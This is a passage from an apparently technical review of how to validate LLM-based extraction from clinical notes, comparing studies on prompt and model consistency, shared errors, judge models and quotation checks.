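Murin's breakdown of the disagreements shows how much depends on the way a study counts "not documented".

| Pair of answers | Share of disagreements between prompts | Three values kept | "No" and "not documented" merged | Abstentions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% | Conflict | Conflict | Not compared |
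| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% | Conflict | Agreement | Not compared |

When the two answers come from the same note, "yes" and "not documented" conflict, because the model either missed the finding in one run or invented it in the other. Merging "no" and "not documented" makes sense here if the user only needs to know which patients have the finding.

When the answers come from two notes, "yes" against "not documented" usually means that only one note mentions the fact. Merging "not documented" with "no" would then count every note that omits the fact as evidence against the notes that mention it, and even a flawless model would produce many conflicts. Concordance avoids this by dropping abstentions, but it then detects very little of the instability that Murin measured, because fewer than 500 of the 24,523 disagreements would count.

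The remaining instability affects concordance by changing which notes enter the comparison. Suppose one note states that a patient had a palliative care consultation and another does not mention it. If the model returns "not documented" for the second note, there is nothing to compare. If slightly rewording the prompt makes it return "no", the check finds a conflict that is not in the record. If the first note had denied the consultation, the same error would have made the second note appear to agree with it. A team can estimate how common this error is by running a second prompt on a sample of notes and counting how often "no" becomes "not documented". Murin suggests asking in a separate field whether the note documents the matter.

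Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, give abstentions partial weight. They run a model three times on each heart-scan report and score every pair of answers. Two blanks score 1, a blank against a value scores 0.5, and two numbers *a* and *b* score

exp(−2|*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)).

If three runs return 60, 55 and a blank for the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, the two numbers score 0.92 against each other and 0.5 each against the blank, for an average of 0.64. Half credit for a blank is reasonable when all three runs read the same report, but across three different notes it would penalise patients whose clinicians did not repeat the value in each note.

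Yu and colleagues average this stability score with two others, one for whether the value is medically plausible and one for whether it fits formulas linking the measurements. Of 100 sampled values with a combined score below 0.7, 42 were wrong, compared with 1 of 100 values above it. The study does not show how much of this difference comes from rerunning the model. The formula score also relies on arithmetic relationships between heart scan measurements, which a smoking history lacks.

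### Switching and combining models

Changing the model altered Murin's results more than changing the prompt did. The models assigned each summary one main reason for admission from a list of 47. With the wording fixed, the small and large models chose different reasons for 46% to 48% of summaries. Changing the wording altered the large model's choice for about one summary in eight and the small model's for 26% to 32%. The effect of changing the model was therefore several times that of changing the wording for the large model, but not for the small one.

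Some of these changes only made a label more or less specific. The small model put 44.1% of its admission labels in catch-all categories such as "other", while the large model put 26.4% there. Replacing "other" with "elective procedure" is hardly a contradiction, but it would still cause trouble if a hospital extracted data from older notes with one model and from newer notes with another, because the switch between models could look like a change in the patients.

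Several models together can do better than one model run repeatedly. On the organoid papers, Romanov and colleagues found that five runs of one model reached 89.2% agreement with the scientists, barely an improvement on using fewer runs. A vote among three different models reached 92.1%, and a vote among five reached 93.3%, probably because different models share fewer mistakes than repeated runs of the same one. The test covered only ten papers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

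The value of agreement between models also depends on the field being extracted. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models extract 22 items from each of 91 papers on AI for brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 45.6% of items, and 85.8% of those answers exactly matched an expert reference. The match rate for unanimous answers was 96.6% on simple items, 73.2% on items that needed more interpretation, and 38.1% on the hardest items, although the models were unanimous on only 21 of the hardest. Age at first seizure might behave like a simple item and the reason for stopping a drug like a hard one, so using a single agreement threshold for all fields would be a mistake.

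Differences in wording also inflate disagreement between models. When Sanlier and colleagues counted answers with the same meaning as matches, the match rate for unanimous answers rose to 95.3%. When all four answers differed, at least one had the right meaning in 96.2% of cases. Much of the apparent conflict was therefore about phrasing. *From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026) reports a larger effect in registered trials of brain stimulation. Four models agreed on the stimulated brain region 48.6% of the time by exact wording and 97.0% by meaning, and their average accuracy by meaning was 95.5%.

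In *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026), three models labelled planned actions in samples of hospital discharge summaries and chose exactly the same action 85% of the time. When "start" and "continue" counted as a match because both mean giving the treatment, agreement rose to 92% in one collection and 99% in another. This looser rule would suit a list of current drugs but would hide errors in a study of when treatment began.

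### Accuracy and the cost of review

A stricter agreement rule sends more cases to human reviewers. *Large Language Models Powered Multiagent Ensemble for Mitigating Hallucination* (Huang, Nezafati and colleagues, 2024) measured this with seven open models that are now long out of date. Each model labelled a patient's employment status from the social history in a clinical note. Taking the most common answer gave 95% accuracy and sent 0.4% of notes to review because of ties. Requiring all seven models to agree raised accuracy to 97.6% but sent 39.4% of notes to review.

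Huang and colleagues do not say whether the 97.6% includes the notes sent to review. The 0.4% represents two notes, so the test set had roughly 500. Either way, the reviewers would have opened about 200 notes and found between 13 and 18 errors, or one error per 11 to 15 notes. With seven models voting, one weak model is enough to send a note to review.

Housing status required much less review. Requiring five of seven votes sent 13 of 892 notes to review and raised accuracy from 99.7% to 99.9%. Few patients had housing problems, so accuracy mostly reflects notes that were correctly left unflagged. The Jaccard score, which divides correctly flagged cases by all cases flagged by either the models or the reference, rose from 81.2% to 92.9%. These scores are consistent with 13 correctly flagged notes both before and after the change, with errors falling from three to one.

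Kohli's nine models shared errors, which is a reason to doubt Huang and colleagues' argument that different models are extremely unlikely to invent the same thing independently.

Later studies also found that split answers were wrong far more often than unanimous ones. In *ReviewMap* (2026), three models sorted comments from peer reviews of research papers into categories. They split on 69 of 470 comments, and those 69 contained 30 of the 47 mismatches with human labels. Reviewing only the split comments, 15% of the total, would have found 64% of the mismatches, or one for every 2.3 comments reviewed.

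| Study | Answers compared | Match with reference when unanimous | Match with reference when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanov and colleagues | Five runs of one model | 93.2% | 65.0% (four to one), 55.2% (three to two) |
| Sanlier and colleagues | Four models | 85.8% | 52.7% (three to one) |
| *ReviewMap* | Three models | 95.8% | 56.5% |

Sanlier and colleagues modelled a scheme that accepts unanimous answers, gives three-to-one splits a quick check and sends everything else to full review. They estimated that it would cut reviewers' work by 59%, assuming a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review. If a quick check took half the effort, the saving would be about 54%. The scheme also accepts unanimous errors, which were 43 of 910 answers even when the reviewers ignored differences in wording.

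### Using consistency as an answer key

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) used agreement to compare models without expert labels. The models read the notes of 121 lung cancer patients and traced each patient's path through a treatment guideline. This task takes more reasoning than extraction, and the best models chose the same final treatment as an oncologist for only 36.4% of patients.

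The team built the substitute answer key by running each model ten times on each note. If more than 90% of the runs agreed, the team treated the most common answer as correct for that model. Notes with less agreement counted as errors. A model's score was therefore close to the share of notes on which it was consistent. The best version of this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores based on the oncologists' labels.

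That correlation appears to be across eight model set-ups, not individual patients. Seven of them matched the oncologists on 29.8% to 36.4% of treatments, with standard errors of about four points, so their true order is uncertain. The eighth, Llama 3.3, scored only 11.2%, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The result supports using consistency to spot a very weak model, but gives little support for using it to choose between good ones.

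Unell and colleagues also tested whether consistency could identify wrong answers for individual patients. They trained a classifier on some of the oncologists' labels, using agreement within and between models, and it reached an average ranking score of 0.804. Llama's frequent errors made the task easier and raised the average. The correlation between a model's consistency and its accuracy ranged from 0.935 for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort to 0.129 for DeepSeek-R1, so a team needs some labels to find out how well consistency predicts accuracy for its own model.

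### What carries over to separate notes

The lessons about phrasing, abstentions and keeping to one prompt and model version apply most directly to comparisons between a patient's notes. Without them, such comparisons will show differences that have nothing to do with the patient.

Rerunning the model on the same note also measures how much disagreement arises by chance. Suppose the extracted answers to a yes-or-no field differ in 12% of pairs of notes from the same patient, and in 4% of pairs of runs on the same note. Chance would produce about 4% disagreement between two equally clear notes that state the same fact, so most of the 12% needs another explanation.

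The same approach can help with a single outlier, such as the 31 among three 14s in the seizure example. The analyst can rerun the model on that note, reword the prompt and try another model. If the answer changes, the model probably misread or invented the value. If every run returns 31, the note probably contains that number, though not necessarily as the age at onset.

Split answers had more errors in all three studies in the table, so it is reasonable to expect that values from conflicting notes will be wrong more often than values from matching notes. The studies' percentages do not apply to comparisons between notes, however. If five runs on one letter all give the patient's age as 14, the model reads the letter consistently, but the age may still be wrong. Five separate letters that give the same age could be stronger evidence, unless they contain copied text.

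The gain from using five different models does not predict the gain from using five notes, because models differ in the errors they tend to make, while a single model has the same tendencies on every note. Separate notes may have an advantage when the model misreads one clinician's phrasing, because another clinician may have recorded the same information more clearly. Comparing notes could then expose some of the errors that recur in every rerun, but none of these studies tested this.

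The studies also provide little evidence about fabrication when notes do not mention a field. Romanov and colleagues chose organoid papers that contained most of the features in question. In Sanlier and colleagues' data, all four models returned "not reported" for only eight of 2,002 items. The accuracy of unanimous answers about well-documented facts does not show how often a model will invent the same answer for several notes that omit the field.

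## Experiments on errors that repeat

A model is most likely to give the same unsupported answer for several notes when the notes share a cue that suggests it. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found such cues in social histories, which cover a patient's habits, work and home life. When a history mentioned alcohol or smoking, the models often reported drug use that the history did not support.

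### Drug use inferred from drinking and smoking

The histories came from the MIMIC part of the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), in which annotators marked each patient's alcohol, tobacco and drug use. The model first picked out any words about drugs, then classified the patient's drug use as current, past or none. A false positive was an answer of "current" or "past" where the annotators had marked drug use as none or unknown.

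In the table of false-positive rates, drinkers and smokers are patients whose history records current or past use.

| Model and prompt | Drinkers | Other patients | Smokers | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 66.2% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 36.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 30.2% | 20.0% |
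| Llama-3.1-70B, warning | 40.7% | 5.4% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 25.9% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training on SHAC | 73.1% | 37.4% | 74.1% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training on SHAC | 32.4% | 12.2% | 36.4% | 7.3% |
| Med42-70B, three examples | 66.9% | 16.2% | 57.4% | 19.5% |
| Med42-70B, step-by-step reasoning | 48.3% | 6.8% | 35.2% | 13.7% |
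| Qwen-72B, three examples | 62.8% | 46.8% | 53.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-72B, step-by-step reasoning | 29.0% | 19.8% | 23.5% | 17.1% |

Med42, a version of Llama adapted for medicine, was no better than the general model. With three examples, Qwen reported drug use too readily for all patients. Its error rate was the same for smokers as for other patients, so smoking was not the main cause of its errors.

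To test whether the mentions caused the errors, Sakib and colleagues deleted them. Without the mentions of alcohol, Llama-3.1-70B's error rate for drinkers fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. The rate for other patients also fell, from 28.8% to 25.2%, so the gap between the groups shrank only from 37 to 30 percentage points. The mentions cause some errors, but most of the gap must come from something else in drinkers' histories.

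The same model also made more errors for men. With no examples in the prompt, it wrongly reported drug use for 71.2% of male drinkers and 53.7% of female drinkers. Among patients who did not drink, the rates were similar, at 28.4% for men and 29.1% for women. Among drinkers, Qwen made this error more often for women (68.3%) than for men (60.6%). The percentages imply that only 41 of the 145 drinkers were women, so these gaps are imprecise.

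The most effective prompt combined the three examples with an instruction to reason step by step. It cut Llama-3.1-70B's rate for drinkers from 66.2% to 33.8%. The examples alone had cut it to 48.3%, so the reasoning instruction accounts for about 14 of the 32 points. A warning not to infer one habit from another helped Llama and Qwen but only lowered Med42's rate from 66.9% to 62.8%. Training the small Llama model on SHAC more than halved its rate. No change to the prompt or the training brought the rate for drinkers below about 29%.

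These models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. The study also doesn't give a rate for fabrication alone, because its false positives come from "none or unknown" histories, which include both those that deny drug use and those that don't mention it.

### How one cue could mislead on every note

Sakib and colleagues did not compare notes from the same patient, so it is only an inference that the error would repeat across a patient's notes. The inference is plausible because those notes tend to contain the same cues. If a man drinks, most of his social histories will mention it, often in copied text, and nearly all his notes will give his sex.

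How many errors the check detects depends on whether the model repeats them across a patient's notes. Suppose each drinker has four notes that all deny drug use, and the model is wrong on 66.2% of notes. If the errors are independent, the model is wrong on all four notes for 19% of patients and right on all four for 1%. Its answers conflict for the other 80%, so the check flags those patients. But the same error rate could arise if the model were wrong on every note for 66.2% of patients and right on every note for the rest. The check would then flag nobody, and two-thirds of the patients would have a false history with perfect concordance. Real errors probably fall between these extremes.

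Concordance can miss even independent errors when a patient's notes don't mention drugs. The model should then abstain on every note, but concordance leaves out abstentions. If the model returns "current" for two of four such notes and abstains on the other two, the two false values match and concordance is 1.

A similar error appears in one case in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, where adding the patient's age and clinical history led a model to report a rib fracture that the radiology report did not confirm. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but age and history appear in note after note, so the same error could repeat. Asking the models how sure they were would not have helped much, since their stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (at most 0.124).

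### Correlations planted in training data

Sakib and colleagues suspect that models learn such associations from their training text. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) planted associations of known strength to test how learning them affects error detection.

They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including birth city, university and employer, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. For each attribute, a person received the value assigned to their surname with probability ρ, and a random value otherwise. The surname was therefore uninformative at ρ = 0 and nearly always predicted the attribute at ρ = 0.9.

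To make the models hallucinate, the team changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training data and asked where these new people were born. Detectors then had to separate answers about people in the training data from answers about the new people. Some detectors measured how uncertain the model was about its words. Others used its attention patterns, or a classifier trained on its internal activity. Several worked well at ρ = 0, but their performance dropped sharply as ρ rose, and most failed at 0.9. The same happened when the team taught the invented facts to an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

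Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people also worked less well as ρ rose. The models refused fewer questions about unknown people and wrongly refused more about known ones. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models a tenth of that size. The agreement check relies on these "I don't know" answers.

The team planted a second association between a question's wording and a person's profession. A detector based on the model's uncertainty was almost perfect without the association, but its performance collapsed as the association grew stronger. A clinic's note template, which would be the same at every visit, might act as a similar cue, but nobody has tested this.

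Wang and colleagues measured whether repeated answers agreed, which the planted experiments did not. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models each factual question ten times. They estimated how strongly a question and an answer were associated from how often Wikipedia articles mentioned their subjects together. The stronger the association, the more consistent the ten answers were. One question asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. A model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery, which has a much stronger link to "computer scientist" than the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

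The consistency figures appear to average over right and wrong answers, and answers strongly associated with the question may also be right more often, so the rise in consistency is weaker evidence about errors than it looks. The error-detection results are more direct evidence. On the two smaller models, every detector got worse as the association strengthened, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations.

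A mathematical model in the same paper shows why confidence is a poor guide here. Each example is labelled +1 or −1. In one region of the data, a surface feature predicts the label 99% of the time, and elsewhere the two labels are equally likely. Where the feature predicts +1, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Wang and colleagues prove that, given enough data and some technical conditions, a class of models that fit every training example and still generalise will output close to 0.98 there, even for new examples. Any confidence threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts those guesses. Where the labels are equally likely, outputs for new examples are close to zero, so a threshold rejects them. The proof covers a simplified kind of learning that only approximates very large neural networks.

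In all these experiments the models answered from memory. A model reading a note that clearly states a fact has better evidence than an association. The results are therefore most likely to apply when the note omits the fact, which leaves the model in much the same position as when it is asked about an unknown person.

*Too Consistent to Detect* measured how stable errors affect a consistency check. Four models each answered trivia and science questions once in the normal way and 15 more times with some randomness. When the wrong answers varied, semantic entropy, a measure of how much the answers vary, separated right from wrong with ranking scores of 0.82 to 0.92. When all 16 answers were the same wrong answer, the scores fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Such a drop is close to inevitable because the method relies on differences between answers.

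### Two prompts that agreed on Rett syndrome notes

*Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* compares agreement with expert labels on real patient records. The two "LLMs" in the title are one model, Claude Opus 4.6, prompted either as an expert in clinical text or as a specialist physician. Four clinicians reviewed the notes and labelled six-month windows of treatment as positive or negative for diarrhoea, a common side effect of trofinetide.

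| Answers from the two prompts | Windows | Matched the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 44 | 23 (52.3%) |
| Both "no" | 134 | 113 (84.3%) |
| Split, treated as "no" | 11 | 8 (72.7%) |

Agreement on "yes" was right only about half the time, less often than a split vote. However, the experts labelled only 47 of the 189 windows positive, so answering "no" every time would have matched them in 75% of windows. Agreement on "yes" raised the probability of diarrhoea from 25% to 52%, which is useful but far from proof. The samples are also small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 38% to 66% for agreement on "yes" and 43% to 90% for split votes, so the data do not show that split votes were more reliable.

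The team attributes this to the clinicians applying a higher threshold. Both prompts detected diarrhoea that the notes documented, but the clinicians considered it too mild or too well controlled to count. Later results partly support this explanation. After the team corrected the treatment start dates and added newer notes, 31 of 52 positive windows matched the experts (59.6%). When the prompts also required diarrhoea to be causing concern or a change in treatment, 30 of 42 did (71.4%). The stricter wording removed nine false positives but also one true positive. However, the team chose that wording using the same windows, and the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

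The team attributed all 29 remaining errors to differences in threshold, evidence in a neighbouring window, or evidence missing from the notes searched. It assigned these causes by rule, without rereading the notes, and the rule had no category for misreading. The clinicians made their decisions as a group without a written guideline. The threshold explanation is reasonable, but some of the errors may be misreadings that occurred with both prompts.

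In a check of 17 other features, clinicians disagreed with the pipeline in 10 of 102 cases, mostly because it had treated a problem in the patient's past history as a current one. Clinicians tend to carry past history from note to note, so the model could repeat this mistake at every visit.

The pipeline also shows how combining notes can hide unstable answers. It marks a window positive if any note in it is positive, so a window with five positive notes stays positive if one becomes negative on a rerun. Between any two of three runs, the combined answer changed for 7 to 9 of the 2,260 notes, but no window changed. The reported accuracy was therefore 84.2% with a standard deviation of zero.

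Even 84.2% is only slightly better than the 82.5% that would have come from marking every patient positive at six months and negative at all other times, without reading any notes. Both prompts told the model how long the patient had been taking the drug, so it could have used time as a shortcut. It probably did not rely on this much, since it found diarrhoea in only 45.5% of patients at six months, while the experts found it in 63.6%.

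### A majority that mistook real papers for inventions

References in research papers offer a cleaner test, because bibliographic databases usually show whether a paper exists. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well language models and other tools detect invented or inaccurate references. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged the same 132 references. The majority verdict was right for 97.5% of the 80 invented references, which came from real incidents. It was right for only 32.7% of the 52 references to real papers, and called the other 35 invented.

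The majority called 113 references invented, and 78 of them (69%) were. Invented references made up 61% of the sample, so the majority's verdict added little. DeepSeek alone was right on 87.1% of the references, compared with 72.0% for the majority.

The 32.7% does not apply to real papers in general, because the benchmark itself had first mislabelled all 52 papers as invented, so they were unusually hard cases. The experiment also counted "uncertain" answers as "invented", which may explain much of Gemini's poor result. In the main test, which left out uncertain answers, Gemini wrongly flagged only 5% of real papers.

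The main test is better evidence that models share errors. Of the 513 real references, about 24 (4.7%) were flagged by at least 11 of the 12 models. If the models had made independent errors at their individual rates, this would have happened to only a few references in a million.

Recent publication dates led models from different developers to make the same mistake. The benchmark includes 35 real preprints from February 2026, which were newer than every model's training data, and 15 of the 18 checking tools flagged all 35. In a separate set of recent biomedical references, the stated reason for 89% of the models' false alarms was that the date was in the future, compared with 2% for older biomedical papers.

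### Whether different models break the agreement

If repeated errors are specific to one model, comparing its answers with a second model's should reveal many of them. *Too Consistent to Detect* supports this. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong in the same way every time. But Llama-3.1-70B is much larger, so some of the difference may reflect greater accuracy. Young and colleagues also describe errors shared by all four of their models as rare in extraction from clinical trial reports.

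Other studies found much more overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often.

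These results are compatible because the 9.6% includes all the questions that the second model got right or answered inconsistently, while the 87% covers only models that were wrong. A second model can therefore expose many errors by getting the answer right. When it also fails, it will often fail in the same way, and the agreement on a false value may look like strong confirmation.

Adding more models has diminishing returns. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, 30 models are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, whereas *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer agreed more on errors. Choosing models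 from different developers is sensible but does not guarantee independent errors.

Mixing models improved extraction from research papers, so it is still worth using for facts that the notes state. The multiple-choice and estimation tests are more relevant to notes that omit the field being extracted, because those tests gave the models no document containing the answer.

### Whether different prompts or notes help

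In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) conclude that consistency checks depend heavily on varied prompts and are poor at catching subtle factual errors. In the Rett study, varying the prompt helped little. The two prompts produced the same answer for 96.6% of the note-and-feature pairs, and requiring a "yes" from both on the original diarrhoea question changed only 2 of 183 windows compared with using the better prompt alone.

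Changing what a prompt asks for can have a much larger effect. In *HALLMARK*, a shorter prompt reduced the share of real references that GPT-5.1 flagged from 58.0% to 21.2%, but the share of faulty references the model caught also fell, from 91.4% to 72.0%. This and the drug-use results suggest that rewriting a prompt to address a known error is more useful than collecting votes from several prompts that leave the error in place. A team first has to know what the error is, though, and agreement between notes won't reveal it.

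The closest evidence on changing the source text comes from medical exam questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 55% to 59% of questions in three tests, and 13.4% to 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder test, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. Asking the questions again with retrieved passages that gave evidence against the unanimous answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of the 746 answers tested, and irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong answers.

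New text therefore helped when it contained relevant evidence, although most of the wrong answers remained even then. This suggests that a different type of patient note is useful mainly if it documents the field. For example, a psychiatrist's drug history might correct a false answer about drug use that was based on alcohol use, but an operation report that never mentions drugs would not, even though it is a different document by a different author.

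*Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* gave 34 models the same evidence report for each of 169 questions. Their answers became more alike, but closer agreement does not mean greater validity, according to the study. Passages copied from one of a patient's notes to another could likewise make the extracted answers agree without making them more accurate.

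No published experiment appears to have measured how often a model repeats a false value across different types of note about one patient. The nearest substitute is the deletion test on social histories, in which Llama-3.1-70B still reported nonexistent drug use for more than half of the drinkers after every mention of alcohol was removed. Choosing notes that lack one suspected cue may therefore fail to prevent most of the errors.

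## Validating extraction when there are no labels

A model that makes the same mistake on every note will pass a comparison between notes, so a team without labels needs other evidence. The most thorough attempt to gather it comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where Mahbub and colleagues extracted diagnoses of substance use disorder from 919,783 notes about 178,467 patients and ran a series of tests on the results. None of the tests compared a patient's notes with one another.

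### Automatic filters at the Veterans Affairs

All the patients had visits in January 2023 with a code for a substance use disorder. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, searched each note for diagnoses in 11 categories, such as alcohol, opioids and nicotine. The team first chose a prompt using 923 expert-labelled notes, so the project did need some labels. The best prompt reached an F1 score of 0.90 on those notes. F1 combines precision (the share of returned values that are right) with recall (the share of right values that the model returns), and the version used here gave partial credit for partly correct wording.

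The model returned text for 622,551 of about 10.1 million combinations of note and category. Two automatic filters then removed 14.59% of these extractions.

The first filter kept an extraction only if the returned text contained at least one phrase from one list, such as "disorder" or "abuse", and none from another, such as "history", "denies", "quit" or "years". It removed 81,368 extractions. The filter can catch answers of the wrong kind, such as advice to stop smoking, but not an invented answer that is worded like a diagnosis. It also discards some correct answers. For example, it would reject "Alcohol use disorder, in remission for 3 years" because of the word "years". The team accepted such losses because it considered a false diagnosis more harmful than a missed one.

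The second filter tested whether the note supported the extracted text. Software converted the extraction and every stretch of the note of the same length into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It removed the extraction if the best match scored below 0.65, where identical meaning scores 1. This removed another 9,457 extractions. The test can detect text that resembles nothing in the note, but it can't distinguish a current diagnosis from an old one, and "no alcohol use disorder" would probably score as a good match for "alcohol use disorder".

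Phrase rules account for nine-tenths of the 14.59%, and the study does not report how many of the removed extractions were wrong, so the figure is not a fabrication rate.

The second filter did find some fabricated diagnoses, though. It removed only 0.7% of the alcohol extractions, but 24% of those for hallucinogens, 26% for caffeine and 32% for inhalants. Most of the sample that the team inspected came from nearly empty notes, such as "consult completed" or "see admission note", for which the model had returned diagnoses in every category. If a patient had two such notes, the invented diagnoses could match in all 11 categories. A simple precaution is to skip notes that are unlikely to mention the field. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* does this by giving the model only notes that contain a keyword for the clinical feature.

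### Codes, a judge model and an expert

Mahbub and colleagues next compared the remaining extractions with the diagnosis codes for each encounter. Agreement ranged from 75.3% for alcohol to 99.9% for inhalants. They call this strong evidence of validity, but it is very weak evidence for the rare categories. Only 0.07% of patients had an inhalant code, so a model that never returned an inhalant diagnosis would also have agreed with the codes almost every time.

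Codes and other structured entries are also an imperfect reference. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 2,195 of 8,042 items in hospital notes (27%) were inconsistent with the same hospital's tables. Across 6,500 discharge summaries, Murin counted 150 cases of kidney injury that only the billing codes recorded and 103 that only the model found.

The Veterans Affairs team used gpt-oss-20b, a larger model than the extraction model and from another developer, to judge extracted diagnoses that had no matching code. These diagnoses came from 80,006 notes. The judge read the note, marked the extraction as correct or incorrect, and corrected it where needed. Measured against the judge's answers, the extraction model's F1 was 0.80 overall, 0.87 for alcohol and 0.61 for amphetamines. According to the judge, the extraction model often mistook a template or a patient's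 history for a diagnosis, or inferred a disorder from words such as "heavy drinker". The scores cover only cases in which the extraction model returned something, so they leave out the diagnoses it missed entirely.

A clinical psychologist then reviewed 100 of these notes. The psychologist and the judge agreed on 87.7% of extracted diagnoses without a code (Gwet's AC1 of 0.80). F1 on the 100 notes fell from 0.82 to 0.78 when the psychologist's labels were used as the reference instead of the judge's, so the judge's labels slightly overstated the model's performance. One expert's review of 100 notes is enough to show that the judge was not wildly wrong, but not to measure its accuracy on rare diagnoses. The sample also came only from notes with at least one uncoded diagnosis, so it can't show how often the model is wrong when its extracted diagnosis matches a code.

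*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies in which judge models agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One judge's agreement dropped from 83% to 51% when it had to match the majority of experts instead of any one of them.

Judges are also much better at detecting added or altered text than at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight judge designs a sound clinical note and a flawed copy. The judges scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of cases if it contained added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% if it lacked a fact, where 50% is chance. Listing the facts from the consultation first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. In extraction, a judge is therefore more useful for checking a returned value than for checking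 an abstention.

### Predicting later care

The last stage tested predictive validity, meaning whether the extracted diagnoses predicted an outcome they ought to predict, in this case a visit to specialist addiction care in the following three months. Of the patients, 28.9% made such a visit. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who made a visit gets a higher predicted risk than one who did not. The AUC was 0.80 for the extracted diagnoses, 0.76 for the codes and 0.84 for both together.

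This is good evidence that the extractions contain real information about patients, but weak evidence that individual values are right. The prediction used the codes as yes-or-no values and the extractions as text, which could include details such as severity. Some extraction errors would also help the prediction. For example, a heavy drinker whom the model wrongly labels as having a disorder may well be more likely than average to need specialist care.

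Among 7,014 patients with an alcohol diagnosis in their notes but no alcohol code, the AUC was 0.67 for the extractions and 0.50 for the codes. The AUC for the codes had to be 0.50 because nobody in this group had a code. But everyone had an extracted diagnosis, so the 0.67 must come from differences in the extracted wording and doesn't test whether the diagnoses were real.

Mahbub and colleagues merged the results from all the notes of an encounter before comparing them with the codes. This hid any conflicts between notes, so none counted against an extraction. For data without structured labels, they suggest checking agreement across notes as future work, with low concordance as a sign of a higher risk of spurious extraction. They report no results for this check.

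### Asking for a quotation

A more direct test of support is to ask the model for the words it based its answer on. *CONTEXT-PCa*, the protocol for the prostate imaging study, requires the model to return a verbatim quotation with every value. Software then searches the source document for the quotation, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. If the quotation isn't there, the software discards the value and flags the case.

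The protocol illustrates the rule with an invented clinic letter that mentions diabetes, high blood pressure and a father with prostate cancer. The model returns "true" for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and quotes "long-standing COPD". Those words are not in the letter, so the rule replaces the value with a blank. The protocol has no results yet, so nobody knows how many values the rule will remove.

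The rule also applies to "no" answers. The model can return "false" for heart disease only because the letter explicitly records no history of it. If the letter didn't mention heart disease, the model would have nothing to quote and would have to abstain. The rule could prevent much of the confusion between "no" and "not documented", which caused most of the disagreements between Murin's prompts.

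But strict matching will lose some good values. *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary question answering, found that 93% of the excerpts quoted by Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source exactly, compared with 42% for Mistral Small 4. Most of the unmatched excerpts differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases, and in a set of 100, only 19 contained invented text. Unmatched quotations are therefore worth checking before deleting their values.

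The bigger weakness of quotation checks is that a genuine quotation may not support the answer. In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract six symptoms and family history of colorectal cancer from 578 notes, for which a clinician had labelled 4,033 note-finding pairs. In one case, the model reported abdominal pain but quoted a sentence about rectal bleeding. A quotation check would pass this answer because the sentence does appear in the note.

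Hooman and colleagues added a judge to test whether the quotation supported the finding, and a further step to correct the answer. The system flagged 367 answers. The judge found that the text did not support the claim in context for 222 of them, while only 8 had a quotation with no basis in the note. These are the system's own classifications, but measured against the clinician's labels, the process raised precision from 0.764 to 0.849. Of 133 changed answers, 98 became right and 35 became wrong.

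Recall barely changed, from 0.705 to 0.702. The final system still missed about 30% of the findings the clinician marked as present, even though it included a search for missed evidence.

### Looking for support in the patient's other notes

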